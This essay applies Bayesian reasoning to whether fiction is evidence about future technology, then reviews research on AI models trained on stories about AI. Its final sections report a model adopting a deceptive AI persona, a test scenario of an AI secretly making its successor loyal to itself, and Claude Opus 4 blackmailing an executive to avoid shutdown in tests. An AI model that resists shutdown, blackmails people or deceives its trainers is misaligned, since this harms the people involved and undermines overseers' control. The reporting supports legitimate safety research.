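Two witnesses usually provide much stronger evidence than one. If the woman and a colleague reached their views independently, with the same chances of 0.6 and 0.1 and no film involved, their agreement would raise the friend's credence from 10% to 80%. If a film independently had a one-in-three chance of persuading each of them, their agreement would raise it only to about 27%.

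However, the film might not influence each witness independently. In the extreme case, it has a one-in-three chance of persuading everybody and otherwise persuades nobody. The chance that both witnesses make the claim is then about 0.57 if it is true and 0.34 if it is false, so the friend should end up at about 16%, slightly lower than the 17% that one witness would justify. The second witness adds a little support for the claim, but their agreement also makes it more likely that the film persuaded them both. If a very large crowd all made the claim, the friend's credence would fall back almost to 10%.

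Real audiences aren't so uniform, but the extreme case shows why the number of people who share a fear can be a poor guide to whether it is justified, and why a listener would learn more from one person who had never seen the film.

### Disbelief that came from a story

Fiction can also make people disbelieve a claim. A person might think AI takeover is silly because the only version they have seen was a film with a robot army and bad dialogue. Another who grew up watching Data, the kindly android in *Star Trek*, might be unable to take the idea of a hostile machine seriously. Their confidence is no better founded than the fear of someone frightened by Skynet.

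The same discount applies to denials that a story may have caused. Suppose a man in computing says that the new system is not dangerous, and the chance that he would say this is 0.6 if he is right and 0.1 if he is wrong. His statement should lower the friend's credence that the system is dangerous from 10% to about 1.8%. If the friend learns that a silly film would have caused him to say this one time in three, whether or not the system is dangerous, the credence should go back up to about 5.7%. It should not go above 10%, because a bad reason for denying a danger is not evidence that the danger is real.

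Anyone who discounts worried people's opinions because of the films they have seen should therefore also ask which films the unworried people have seen. If fiction influenced both groups equally, the two discounts don't cancel, because both groups' opinions become weaker evidence. The listener then has to rely more on the prior and on whatever reasons people can give.

### Does science fiction change opinions?

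The one-in-three figure was invented. Researchers can test how often a film causes people to adopt an opinion, and the few results so far don't support the simple picture of a public frightened by films.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied opinions on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that come from films. In an article for Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe their survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018. They gave people a list of popular films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their views on the weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half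 answered it afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" affected people's answers.

Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more opposed if the questions about films had come first, but this was true only of the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans' opposition probably has more to do with the weapons than with the films.

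That may be right, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. Heavy viewers chose to watch those films, and whatever drew them to science fiction might also have turned them against the weapons. The viewers didn't choose the order of the questions, so varying it avoids this problem, but it tests only whether a reminder changes people's answers. A film seen in childhood could have shaped somebody's opinion so long ago that a reminder would no longer change it. Young and Carpenter also point out that few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. This is weak evidence because, as Klement says, the causes of most of our beliefs are hidden even from us.

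Interviews in Hungary suggest that films may affect what people can picture more than what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 university students, none of them studying science or engineering, to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what they thought would actually happen. The students described bad futures easily, often drawing directly on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, and about a third used the name of a well-known work as shorthand, as in "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and education but little idea of how anyone would live.

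The students didn't usually treat the films as predictions. But they tended to think that milder versions of the same problems could be real, so the films may also have indirectly influenced their expectations. Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of students who had grown up without science fiction. Such a group would be hard to find, since even people who have never seen *The Terminator* know roughly what happens in it. In a literature review, Pintér (2026) also finds that science fiction's effect on the public's view of AI is complex and depends heavily on context.

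If these findings are roughly right, a listener shouldn't assume that an ordinary person's fear of AI came from a film. The discount for most people may be much smaller than the one in the calculation, though it could be considerable for a devoted fan. The easiest way to judge the discount for a particular person is to ask what other reasons they have for the fear.

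## How examined arguments make the fictional origin irrelevant

A science fiction fan who is afraid of armed drones may well mention a film when asked why. She may also mention what the drones cost, how many a factory can build in a month, and how few of the defences against them work. A listener can check those facts without having seen the film. Once he has checked them, should the film still affect his credence that armed drones are dangerous?

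Write H for the claim, A for the argument or evidence that he has examined, and S for the story. The story makes no further difference if

*P(H | A, S) = P(H | A)*

where the upright bar means "given". In that case A screens S off from H, even if the story was useful to him before he knew A.

### Reichenbach's sick actors

Reichenbach introduced the term in his book *The Direction of Time*. One of his examples is a small touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's numerical version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each of them then has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill. On other nights each has a 10% chance.

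Each actor is ill on 17% of nights overall. If the two illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. A stage manager who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise his estimate of the chance that the leading lady is ill too, from 17% to about 43%. If he already knows whether the food was bad, the leading man's health should not change his estimate, which should be 80% if the food was bad and 10% if it was fine.

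Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds Reichenbach's wording ambiguous about how much screening off requires. Reichenbach may have meant only that *bad* food makes one actor's illness irrelevant to the other's, or that good food does so as well. The difference matters for stories because someone who has examined a strong argument may be able to ignore a film on the same subject, but someone who has only failed to find an argument can't necessarily ignore it, since the film's writer might have noticed something they missed.

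### From speakers to stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) applies screening off to the people who make claims. In his example, Arthur hears two surprising statements about rocks, one from Barry, a famous geologist, and one from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record. Knowing nothing else, Arthur gives Barry's statement a 90% chance of being true and Charles's 10%. Barry and Charles then present full technical cases that turn out to be equally good, and Arthur looks up the references and finds them correct. He should now consider Barry's statement only slightly more likely to be true than Charles's, if at all.

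Arthur also hears from David, who gives a detailed argument about physics, and from Ernie, whose argument contains several leaps of faith. Each insists that he can't explain it any better. If Arthur then learns that they have the same credentials, he should still find David's argument much more convincing, whether they are both physicists or both clowns. A listener who knows a speaker's authority still wants to hear the argument, but has very little left to learn from that authority after fully understanding the argument.

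Yudkowsky explains the difference with a chain of causes. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is evidence of truth only because it is evidence of good arguments, so anyone who has the arguments no longer needs it. He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90%, and knowing that it is night doesn't change that estimate.

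The same reasoning works for stories. A novel is evidence for a claim only insofar as the novelist noticed something that makes the claim likely to be true and wrote in response to it. It is usually much weaker evidence than a geologist's opinion, because novelists have many other reasons to write. A reader who examines what the novelist noticed no longer needs the novel as evidence.

Charles's case matters as much as Barry's because a good argument also removes the *disadvantage* of a bad source. Once the references check out, Arthur has no reason to trust the statement less because a teenage delinquent made it. A film about a time-travelling assassin is about as disreputable a source as Charles, and someone who has checked an argument for the film's central claim likewise has no reason to trust the claim less because it appeared in the film.

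### A trend behind both the story and the event

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 claims like "people will one day commute in small electric aircraft", and 100 of them are true. Some of these claims have a known technical trend, K, that points towards them, such as batteries getting lighter every year. The chance that K exists is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since plenty of trends lead nowhere. Writers notice trends, so the chance that somebody writes a story about the claim is 0.5 if there is a trend and 0.2 if there isn't. Assume that writers know nothing else that bears on the claim, and that their stories don't influence what engineers build.

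| | True claims | False claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend and story | 40 | 180 | 18.2% |
| Trend, no story | 40 | 180 | 18.2% |
| Story, no trend | 4 | 108 | 3.6% |
| Neither | 16 | 432 | 3.6% |

If a reader knows only that someone has written a novel about flying commuters, the claim could be in either of the rows with a story. Together, those rows contain 44 true claims and 288 false ones, so her credence should rise from 10% to about 13.3%. The likelihood ratio is 0.44 divided by 0.32, or 1.375.

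A reader who knows about the batteries should start from the 80 true and 360 false claims that have a trend behind them, which gives a credence of 18.2%. If she then comes across the novel, 40 true and 180 false claims remain, and her credence is still 18.2%. It would also be 18.2% if she learned that nobody had written such a novel.

For somebody who knows nothing about batteries, the novel raises the probability of the claim by more than three percentage points. That increase comes entirely from the chance that its author had noticed the trend, so the novel gives no further evidence to a reader who already knows about the trend. Readers of Cleve Cartmill's 1944 atomic bomb story who had followed the published work on fission were in roughly this position.

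A story also can't make up for a missing trend. If the reader finds that batteries stopped improving years ago, her credence should fall to 3.6%, and no number of novels about flying to work should raise it.

Real writers may respond to more than one development. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if two events share two common causes, someone who knows about one cause should still expect the events to go together because of the other. Suppose the reader knows about the batteries but not that aviation regulators have begun drafting rules for small electric aircraft. Say the chance that regulators are drafting rules is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, and that, where batteries are improving, the chance of a story is 0.6 if regulators are drafting rules and 0.4 if they aren't. The novel should then raise her credence from 18.2% to about 20.1%. Once she also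 knows about the regulators, the novel again gives her no further evidence about the claim.

She may also know only that batteries are getting better, not how fast. Improvement of 15% a year makes both the novel and the aircraft more likely than improvement of 2% a year does, so she could still learn a little from the novel about the rate.

### Readers who misjudge the evidence

In the example, the reader knew for certain whether the trend was real. Usually people have to judge whether a trend is real, and they sometimes get it wrong. The next table keeps the same numbers, except that the reader now has only her own opinion that batteries are improving. Her accuracy is the chance that her opinion is right, which is the same whether or not batteries are improving.

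| Reader's accuracy | Credence after judging the trend real | Credence after adding the story |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 13.3% |
| 70% | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| 90% | 16.4% | 17.4% |
| 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |

The better she is at judging trends, the less the story adds. The story affects her estimate only by making her slightly more confident that the trend exists, so it can't raise that estimate above the 18.2% she would reach if she knew the trend existed.

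A reader may also understand an argument and still be unsure how strongly it supports its conclusion. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, give the example of wood shavings on the floor of a man's office. Perhaps the shavings are strong evidence that he carves wood there, or perhaps they came in on his boots. Learning that he does carve there should make us more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. They conclude that we can't cleanly separate evidence about a claim from evidence about how good our evidence is. If writers tended to choose ideas with strong arguments behind them, an idea's appearance in a story could therefore give an uncertain reader some evidence that the argument for it is strong. That evidence would probably be weak, because so much else goes into the choice of a plot.

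Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and judging one step in an argument may take thirty years of experience. He thinks people should trust a statement about probability slightly more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a leading figure in the subject, than if it comes from Yudkowsky himself. A story gains credibility this way only when its author has relevant expertise, as Nevil Shute did when he wrote about metal fatigue. Most people who write about flying commuters have no special knowledge of the problems with batteries.

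Robin Hanson made a more damaging objection in the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He wrote that people rarely give their full technical case to an audience that can understand it, and that the arguments they do present are often only a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said people generally give authority too much weight when they could partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, because so many observations bear on it that someone who tries to check them all alone will do even worse than someone who tries to choose an authority. Seventeen years later, another commenter argued that much of the public now gives authority too little weight. Popular cranks often debate better than experts, and one flaw that a layman can't see may ruin an otherwise plausible argument.

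Hanson's objection seems right, and it applies to stories. Suppose the argument that the science fiction fan gives for fearing drones is a tenth of what convinced her, and most of the rest is films. The listener can still give her argument whatever weight it deserves, but he shouldn't adopt her level of confidence, since most of it doesn't come from the argument. If he can't follow the argument, it hasn't screened off anything for him, and he still has to judge how reliable she is as a witness.

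### Is a reader's own verdict evidence?

The accuracy table was based on the assumption that the reader's mistakes were unrelated to the story. But a film might affect how she judges the argument. Suppose a woman goes through an argument for H step by step and finds it convincing, then remembers that she has loved films about H since childhood. Should she rely on the argument, or discount her own verdict as a friend would discount her testimony?

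Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks how many pieces of evidence a person has after she judges a claim on the basis of some evidence. She has the original evidence and the fact that a reasonable person judged the claim to be true. Using both would be double counting, since she made the judgment only because of the evidence. Either the judgment or the evidence may screen off the other, as a suspect's known presence at a crime scene makes his fingerprints there redundant.

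If her judgment screens off the evidence, the films matter a lot, because all she has left to go on is that someone like her found the argument convincing. In the battery example, suppose she recognises 90% of real trends, but her fondness for the films makes her accept 40% of imaginary ones instead of 10%. Her verdict that the trend is real would then justify a credence of only about 12.9%, compared with 16.4% for a reader without the bias. But if the evidence screens off her judgment, a good argument supports the claim as strongly for her as for anybody else.

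Weatherson argues that judgments do not screen off evidence. If they did, the woman would presumably make a second judgment based on her first, which would screen off the first, and then a third, until she had no usable evidence left. She could avoid this if each new judgment agreed with the one before, but he shows that requiring this agreement would be unreasonable. He imagines being slightly overconfident about baseball, so that when he is 75% sure a team will win, he ought to be 73% sure. The only credences that would never need correcting are 0%, 50% and 100%, and none of these is sensible when a strong team plays a weak one.

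He also describes a basket that everybody knows contains two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. He says that someone who has made mistakes with simple sums should still believe the basket contains four pieces of fruit, because her evidence obviously entails it.

That seems right for fruit, but less obvious for long arguments. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe Anton, an anaesthetist who has correctly worked out from complicated medical evidence that a patient needs dose B rather than dose A. The hospital's chef then rushes in and confesses to having put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata as a prank. Doctors in this condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. (The chef has made a mistake and the mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but Anton has no way of knowing this.)

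On a view like Weatherson's, Anton may remain highly confident in dose B while doubting that his evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this would allow absurd reasoning. If Anton calculated doses for many more patients, he could look back over the answers he was sure of and conclude that he had an excellent record. He could then infer that the mushrooms hadn't affected him, without having checked any dose by another method.

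They propose that a person's credence in the option their evidence favours should equal the reliability they can expect of their own educated guess. Anton should therefore be 60% confident in dose B. His colleague Anna, who has the same evidence and has heard the same confession, wrongly concludes that dose A is right. She should also be 60% confident in B, not in A. The medical evidence determines which dose they should both favour, and the chef's confession determines how confident they should be in it.

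This rule is better than ignoring either the mushrooms or the medical evidence. It implies that someone with good reason to think films had impaired her reasoning should be less confident even in a sound argument. But Anton had a confession and an error rate to go on, and hardly anyone has evidence like that about *The Terminator*. The survey in which a reminder of science fiction had no significant effect on most people's opinions also suggests that the error rate may be low.

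The doubt also depends on whose reasoning is in question. In the main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot called Aisha calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying so high that a lack of oxygen could have impaired her thinking. The philosopher David Christensen observes that this gives Aisha a reason to distrust her result, but not someone who reads the same dials and charts on the ground. Likewise, a film buff's biases are a problem for her and for anyone who takes her word, but someone who checks her argument and doesn't share those biases can ignore them.

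In *Asymmetries in Peer Disagreement* (2009), Chappell describes Christensen's view that a person's own judgment adds nothing to the evidence behind it, while other people's judgments can serve as checks. Suppose two equally capable people consider evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%, and neither can find the other's mistake. The one who was right should move to 50%, because she has no independent reason to think her colleague made the mistake. The one who was wrong should move to 20%, because the evidence and his colleague's opinion both support it. A reader who worries that films have made an argument look too good would therefore do better to show it to somebody who has never cared for science fiction than to reread it herself.

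### When films decide what people argue about

Films may also affect which claims people look for arguments about. Many clever people have tried to work out how a military computer might turn on its owners, but far fewer have tried to work out how official statistics might slowly become useless. With so many people thinking about a computer revolt, somebody will probably have come up with a plausible argument for it, whether or not it is going to happen.

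Suppose that one attempt to find an argument for a claim yields a passable one with a chance of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. "Passable" means that it sounds reasonable to someone who hasn't checked it. If one person tries once and succeeds, the likelihood ratio is 5. If twenty people try independently, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

*1 − 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or almost 1*

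if the claim is true, and

*1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.88*

if it is false. The likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.14.

| Attempts | Chance of a passable argument if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 35.7% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% | 2.37 | 20.8% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65.1% | 1.53 | 14.6% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 87.8% | 1.14 | 11.2% |

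A listener who hears only that "someone has an argument" for a famous scenario should therefore be much less impressed than one who hears the same about a scenario nobody has thought much about. A claim's popularity in fiction can legitimately reduce how much the existence of an argument raises the listener's credence, but it doesn't lower that credence below the initial 10%.

The damage comes from hearing about only one success. About 10 of the 20 attempts should succeed if the claim is true, and about 2 if it is false. Counting the failures as well would therefore tell us a lot, but people seldom publish arguments they couldn't get to work. If twenty competent people tried and none found even a passable argument, that would be strong evidence against the claim, and a film that had prompted them all to try would have been useful.

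The philosophers' slogan that evidence of evidence is evidence is not true without qualification, so it doesn't guarantee that "someone has an argument" always counts for something. Learning that a card drawn from a full deck is black is evidence that it is the ace of spades, which would make it an ace, but a black card is no more likely to be an ace than a red one. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, accepts that some versions of the slogan have counterexamples and shows that it holds if we add a screening-off condition. McCutcheon, in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, discusses a related distinction between having evidence for a specific piece of evidence and having evidence merely that some such evidence exists. The rumour of an argument is evidence of the second kind, which is the kind that the twenty attempts weaken.

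Once a listener has checked an argument's premises, it doesn't matter whether the argument first appeared in fiction. Suppose twenty neighbours have each searched the same old house for signs of a leaking roof. If a surveyor hears only that one of them found something suspicious, she has little evidence of a leak, because in twenty searches somebody usually finds something. But if the neighbour takes her up to the attic and shows her water dripping through the gap left by a missing slate, she can see the leak for herself, and it doesn't matter how many people searched or which of them had just watched a film about floods.

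Checking an argument's premises has to include looking for what the argument leaves out. People who search only for reasons to believe a claim may collect several true facts that support it and never mention the equally true facts that don't. The number of attempts can also be part of the evidence. If an author tried twenty ways of analysing some data before finding one that showed a striking pattern, a proper check of an argument that relies on that pattern has to cover the other nineteen. The same questions would arise if a religious conviction or a research grant, rather than a film, had prompted the search.

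### Which question to ask first

People are more likely to misjudge a claim if they consider its resemblance to a film before its argument, because they tend to reach the argument already amused or frightened. It is better to start by identifying the argument's premises, then check whether they are true and how strongly they support the conclusion. For a claim about flying commuters, this means looking up how much energy a kilogram of battery holds, how quickly that figure has been rising, and how much energy an aircraft needs.

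It is worth asking what the story could add only after examining the argument. The story's author may have known something that isn't in the argument, as an engineer writing about engines might, and the reader can then try to find out what it was and check that too. If the author knew only what newspaper readers knew at the time, and the argument already includes that knowledge, the story adds nothing. A reader who can't judge the argument and has no one to ask may reasonably give the story a little weight, but in the battery example even a reader who was guessing gained only about three percentage points.

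A person can easily count the same trend twice. Someone with a prior of 10% who doubles the odds because batteries are improving reaches 18.2%. If they then multiply the odds by 1.375 for the novel, they reach 23.4%, although the novelist got the idea from the improvement in batteries. Each likelihood ratio is correct for someone who knows nothing else, but multiplying them treats the novel as independent evidence. Similarly, a magazine article on the future of commuting might quote the price of batteries, an analyst who follows that price, and a novelist who once read about it. A reader who has already taken the price into account should ask what else the analyst knows, but doesn't need to count the novel as further evidence.

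## When stories help bring about what they describe

The reader who knew that batteries were improving had nothing to learn from the novel about flying commuters, but only because no engineer in that example read it. If an engineer had read it and then spent twenty years building the aircraft, the novel would have affected whether its claim came true, regardless of what the novelist knew.

Suppose a novelist lists 2,000 imaginary gadgets and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into a story, and exactly 1,000 do. Engineers eventually build 100 of the gadgets she left out and 130 of those she included, the extra 30 because a few readers took up her ideas. A gadget picked at random from the list has an 11.5% chance of being built, which rises to 13% on learning that it was in a story. The likelihood ratio is about 1.15, even though she chose the gadgets at random.

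This story would still be evidence after we learned what the novelist knew, because she knew nothing and the story made a difference anyway. Learning what happened afterwards might make the story redundant as evidence. For example, someone who has seen a half-finished aircraft in an engineer's workshop doesn't need to know that he got the idea from a book to judge whether the aircraft will be built.

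Stories can help bring about only things that people are able to cause. A magazine story might have persuaded an astronomer to look for planets around Tau Ceti, but it couldn't have affected whether any planets were there.

### Do inventors get their ideas from fiction?

Hugo Gernsback, who in 1926 founded *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine devoted to science fiction, was sure that stories helped bring about what they described. He was an inventor with dozens of patents, and he thought a story worked much like a patent because it disclosed an invention that somebody else could later build, even if the writer had no idea how. In 1952 he told the World Science Fiction Convention that writers should be able to get provisional patents on devices nobody could make yet.

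Patents offer a way to test this idea, the Gernsback hypothesis, because they are public and searchable. The simplest method is to look for inventions that appeared in a story first, and there are many. For example, John Jacob Astor described a magnet-driven railway in an 1894 novel, and an inventor received a US patent for one in 1905. But engineers everywhere were experimenting with electricity and railways at the time, so the inventor could easily have had the idea independently.

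Gernsback's favourite example has this problem, because the story anticipated radar but did nothing to bring it about. In the story, published in 1911, the hero uses a "pulsating polarized ether wave" to find the position and speed of a Martian's spacecraft. This is a fair description of radar, which armed forces adopted in the 1930s. Robert Watson-Watt, the British radar pioneer, had never read the story. When he eventually saw Gernsback's description he was astonished, and from then on he generously maintained that Gernsback was the real inventor. But before Gernsback's story appeared, the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer had already patented a device that detected ships by reflected electrical waves.

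Another method is to look for patents that formally cite a story. An invention must be new to be patented, and an examiner may use a novel to argue that it isn't. An examiner at first rejected Charles Hall's patent application for the waterbed because Robert Heinlein had described a "hydraulic bed" in *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961). Hall got his patent after adding technical details. Samsung later used the tablets in *2001: A Space Odyssey* to argue in court that Apple's design for the iPad wasn't new.

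Such citations are rare. Few stories explain a device well enough for anyone to build it, and examiners, who spend about eighteen hours on an application, can find what they need faster in technical journals. The citations also don't measure influence. The examiner showed that Heinlein had described a waterbed before Hall did, which would be true even if Hall had never read the book.

Patents mention fiction informally much more often. A search of Google Patents found Isaac Asimov's name 75 times, often alongside his Three Laws, and a search for "Star Trek" returns more than 3,000 documents. In some cases the story clearly mattered to the inventors. A New York University patent filed in 1997 uses the word "Metaverse", from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), to explain the purpose of an invention for animating digital characters. In other cases it is hard to tell, because lawyers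 write most patents and may mention *Star Wars* as a quick way to explain a hologram.

The most direct evidence is what inventors say about themselves. Simon Lake, an American engineer who patented a submarine in 1900, called Jules Verne "the director-general of my life" and wrote that he had set out to improve on Verne's *Nautilus*. Lake's submarine dives by filling tanks with water, as Verne's does. But inventors' accounts can be unreliable. According to a popular story, Martin Cooper got the idea for the mobile phone while watching Captain Kirk use his communicator in *Star Trek*. In 2015 Cooper said the story was exaggerated and that he had gone along with something he didn't believe.

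Even Lake's case is weaker than it looks, because the likelihood ratio depends on what would have happened without Verne. Robert Fulton had tested a submarine, also called *Nautilus*, in 1800, and someone would very likely have built a practical one eventually. Verne may mainly have affected who built it and when. Arthur C. Clarke believed that writers had brought spaceflight nearer by decades. If he was right, their stories greatly raised the chance that people would reach the Moon by 1970, but hardly changed the chance that they would ever reach it.

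Fiction has inspired some inventors, a few of them deeply. The patents contain little evidence that it supplies useful technical information, and no evidence that it does so on a large scale.

### Wells, Szilard and the chain reaction

The most famous story said to have come true because somebody read it is H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war set in 1956. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. The following year, in London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and so on. The Nuclear Museum writes that, for Szilard, the novel "triggered a fascination with atomic energy".

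Szilard remembered it differently. He said the book had made a very great impression on him, but that he regarded it as fiction and it hadn't started him thinking about whether such things could happen. He gave more credit to a conversation with Otto Mandl, who thought humanity could stop fighting wars only through a heroic effort to leave the Earth. Szilard replied that if he ever came to agree, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people beyond the solar system. Then, in September 1933, he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed industrial atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard tended to treat such assertions as a challenge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

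Wells's influence is hard to rule out completely, even on this account. Mandl held the exclusive right to publish Wells's books in German. According to Wikipedia's article on *The World Set Free*, Szilard grew up reading Wells and met him in 1929, when Wells urged him to find new sources of energy. Szilard may also have been wrong about what influenced him, as people often are.

Wells and Szilard also had a source in common. Wells knew about atoms from books by Rutherford, William Ramsay and Frederick Soddy, and his novel names all three as scientists who were already discussing how to release atomic energy. Nineteen years later, a report of Rutherford's speech set Szilard thinking. The physics of Rutherford and his colleagues was a common cause of the novel and the chain reaction, so it would have linked the two even if Szilard had never heard of Wells. (In the novel, a scientist solves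 the problem in 1933, the year of Szilard's idea. This must have been luck, because nothing known in 1914 could have told Wells the date.)

Szilard's idea was also further from a bomb than the legend suggests. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog concluded that the patent application he filed in 1934 described "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". Szilard didn't know of any element that would behave as he needed. One of his proposed reactions relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, and another would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. His idea needed nuclear fission, which other scientists didn't discover until late 1938. Szilard was unusually well prepared to see what that discovery meant. Wells may have helped to prepare him, but no novel could have affected whether uranium atoms split.

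Szilard did acknowledge that Wells influenced what he did with his idea. He said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and so he didn't want the patent to become public. He assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep the idea of an atomic bomb hidden, as Physics World recounts, and it stayed secret until 1949. The novel led him to try to prevent what it depicted. The secrecy probably achieved nothing, since the patent contained little that a bomb-maker could have used.

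### Machines trained on stories about machines

Verne's fiction influenced real submarines through a reader who grew up to build them. Stories about AI can have a more direct effect, because developers train language models on them. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the internet. In later stages, called post-training, developers teach the model to behave as a helpful assistant and to solve problems. The pretraining documents include many stories in which AIs lie, resist being switched off and kill people. A model that is told it is an AI might therefore continue the text as if it were one of the AIs in those stories.

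In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sets out this hypothesis and urges AI companies to test it. Misalignment means that an AI's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Turner is also concerned about nonfiction, since a blog post arguing that powerful AIs will probably have bad goals could have the same effect as a novel about such an AI.

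Turner has noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in AI models is suspiciously close to earlier predictions. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* gives three possible explanations. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. Turner told Transformer that this last effect was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

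At least one fairly clear example comes from safety research rather than fiction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published transcripts from an experiment in which a model deceived its trainers. During the training of Claude 4, the new model sometimes adopted the persona of the deceptive AI in those transcripts, and Anthropic had to take extra steps to get rid of it.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

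*Alignment Pretraining* reports the first controlled test of the hypothesis. The researchers trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The training text differed mainly in what it said about AI.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

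The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the scenarios. The researchers kept situations like the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to them.

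| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have led the models to make more misaligned choices, since removing it cut those choices by 14 percentage points in the first group of scenarios and 18 in the second. Adding more bad examples had only a small effect, which didn't spread to the other scenarios. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

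Post-training reduced these differences without eliminating them. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that including bad behaviour early in training may make it easier to train away later, in which case more stories about dangerous computers might even be useful.

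The experiment is weaker evidence about fiction than about writing on AI in general. The artificial documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film summaries, and the filter removed both factual writing and fiction. The researchers also tried stories alone, such as public-domain novels, including Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to include a kindly AI. These worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because so much of a novel is about scenery and other characters. Novels with evil machines might also have a weaker effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

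The experiment's budget allowed for training only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also picked between only two written options, and a model that can act for hours on its own might behave differently.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

In May 2026 Anthropic made a bolder claim, that a model in public use had learned to blackmail from stories about evil AI. The year before, its researchers had given AI models access to an imaginary company's email to see what they would do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4 found out that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. In many runs of such tests, the model threatened to expose him.

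Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it believed the original source of this behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The economist Tyler Cowen, who had raised the possibility before, commented there that the social return to a positive view of the world had never been higher.

The research behind the announcement is more careful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether post-training accidentally encouraged blackmail and concludes that the problem was mostly a gap in what the training covered. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with an email account, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic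 story and continued as an AI in such a story would. They say it most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

The researchers have some evidence for this. In a related test where the AI could sabotage research, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training were tied to the name. The researchers also trained models on computer-written stories about AIs that behave admirably, none specifically about blackmail, and on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

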